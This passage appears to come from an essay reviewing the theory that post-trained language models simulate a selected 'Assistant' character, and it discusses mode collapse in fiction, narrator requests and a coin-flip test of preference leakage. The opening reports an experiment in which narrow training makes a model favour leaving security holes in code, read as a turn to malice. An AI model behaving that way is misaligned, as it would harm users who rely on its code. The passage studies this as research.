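The prediction in the two-character example depends heavily on which characters are included. If we add a careless programmer who starts out ten times as likely as the saboteur and leaves such holes half as often, then after one example the careless programmer is five times as likely as the saboteur, and the theory mostly predicts an incompetent Assistant. Marks replied that the security holes in the experiment were too blatant to look like ordinary carelessness, and that the theory only required malice to become more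 common than before. He also pointed to the archaic bird names. The reader still disagreed about the code but admitted that the birds were harder to explain away, since few people today use those names for fun.

Surprising predictions made in advance would test the theory much better than explanations of known results. Open training data make such predictions possible. Researchers could count which traits occur together in OLMo's pre-training text, use the counts to predict which other traits a narrow piece of training will produce, and only then do the training.

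### The Assistant as a narrator

According to the theory, when a user asks Claude for a ghost story, the network simulates the Assistant writing as a narrator who describes the characters. The story is therefore the Assistant's idea of a ghost story.

On this theory, selecting a single character should make stories less varied. If a hundred equally common authors each use a different favourite setting in 80 percent of their stories, a base model that imitates all of them will use any particular favourite in about 1 percent of its stories. If post-training then selects one of these authors, that author's favourite will appear in 80 percent of the model's stories. Mode collapse could happen this way even if raters had no bias towards familiar text.

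The timing gives this idea some support. Thennal and Hatzel found that after preference training, raising the temperature no longer made OLMo 3 7B's stories much more varied. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that preference training also suppressed traits such as malice and sycophancy in the same model more than any other training stage did. However, both changes could simply be effects of the same training. The theory also doesn't explain why the selected author would love lighthouses, since a helpful, inoffensive person could just as easily write about a bakery.

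If the theory is right, asking for a different narrator should also move the model away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 100 simulated conversations about writing for each model. The models mostly stayed near the Assistant, as they did when helping with code, but requests for a particular authorial voice, such as making a passage "rougher, more ironic", were among the messages that moved them furthest away. Requests for editing kept them close. Wigler and colleagues' life stories also fit the prediction, because detailed profiles gave the narrators personalities that other models could recognise.

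The Assistant's position may make models worse at writing fiction. In Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was among the roles least like the default Assistant. Steering Llama's base model towards the Assistant made it less likely to describe itself as creative, curious or open-minded. Steering the post-trained Llama and Gemma strongly away from the Assistant made them write mystical, poetic prose, which isn't necessarily better. Lu and colleagues did not have readers judge any stories, so it is still a guess that the Assistant's position contributes to dull machine prose.

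The Assistant's preferences might also affect text the model writes in someone else's voice. To test this, Marks, Lindsey and Olah wrote a message in which a user tossed a coin and promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task for heads and another for tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. In one version, heads meant a probability problem, which Claude tends to choose, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The pattern held across 50 versions, while the base model typically gave the two results about equal chances.

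A coin flip doesn't depend on the Assistant's preferences, so a good simulation of the user would have produced each outcome about equally often. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they also consider it possible that the network itself has acquired the preferences. Either way, the result suggests that the Assistant's preferences could influence what happens to characters in a story, even when the narrator is someone else.

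None of these studies tested that with fiction. The models from *Story Imprinting* would be a poor choice because they trained on stories about spreadsheets and might write more of them for that reason alone. A cleaner test would change a model's preference about spreadsheets through ordinary conversations that contain no fiction, then have it write stories about office life. Readers who didn't know about the training would rate how warmly each narrator treats spreadsheets. If the theory is right, the stories should shift in the same direction as the preference, and the shift should be smaller when the prompt supplies a narrator with a strong personality.
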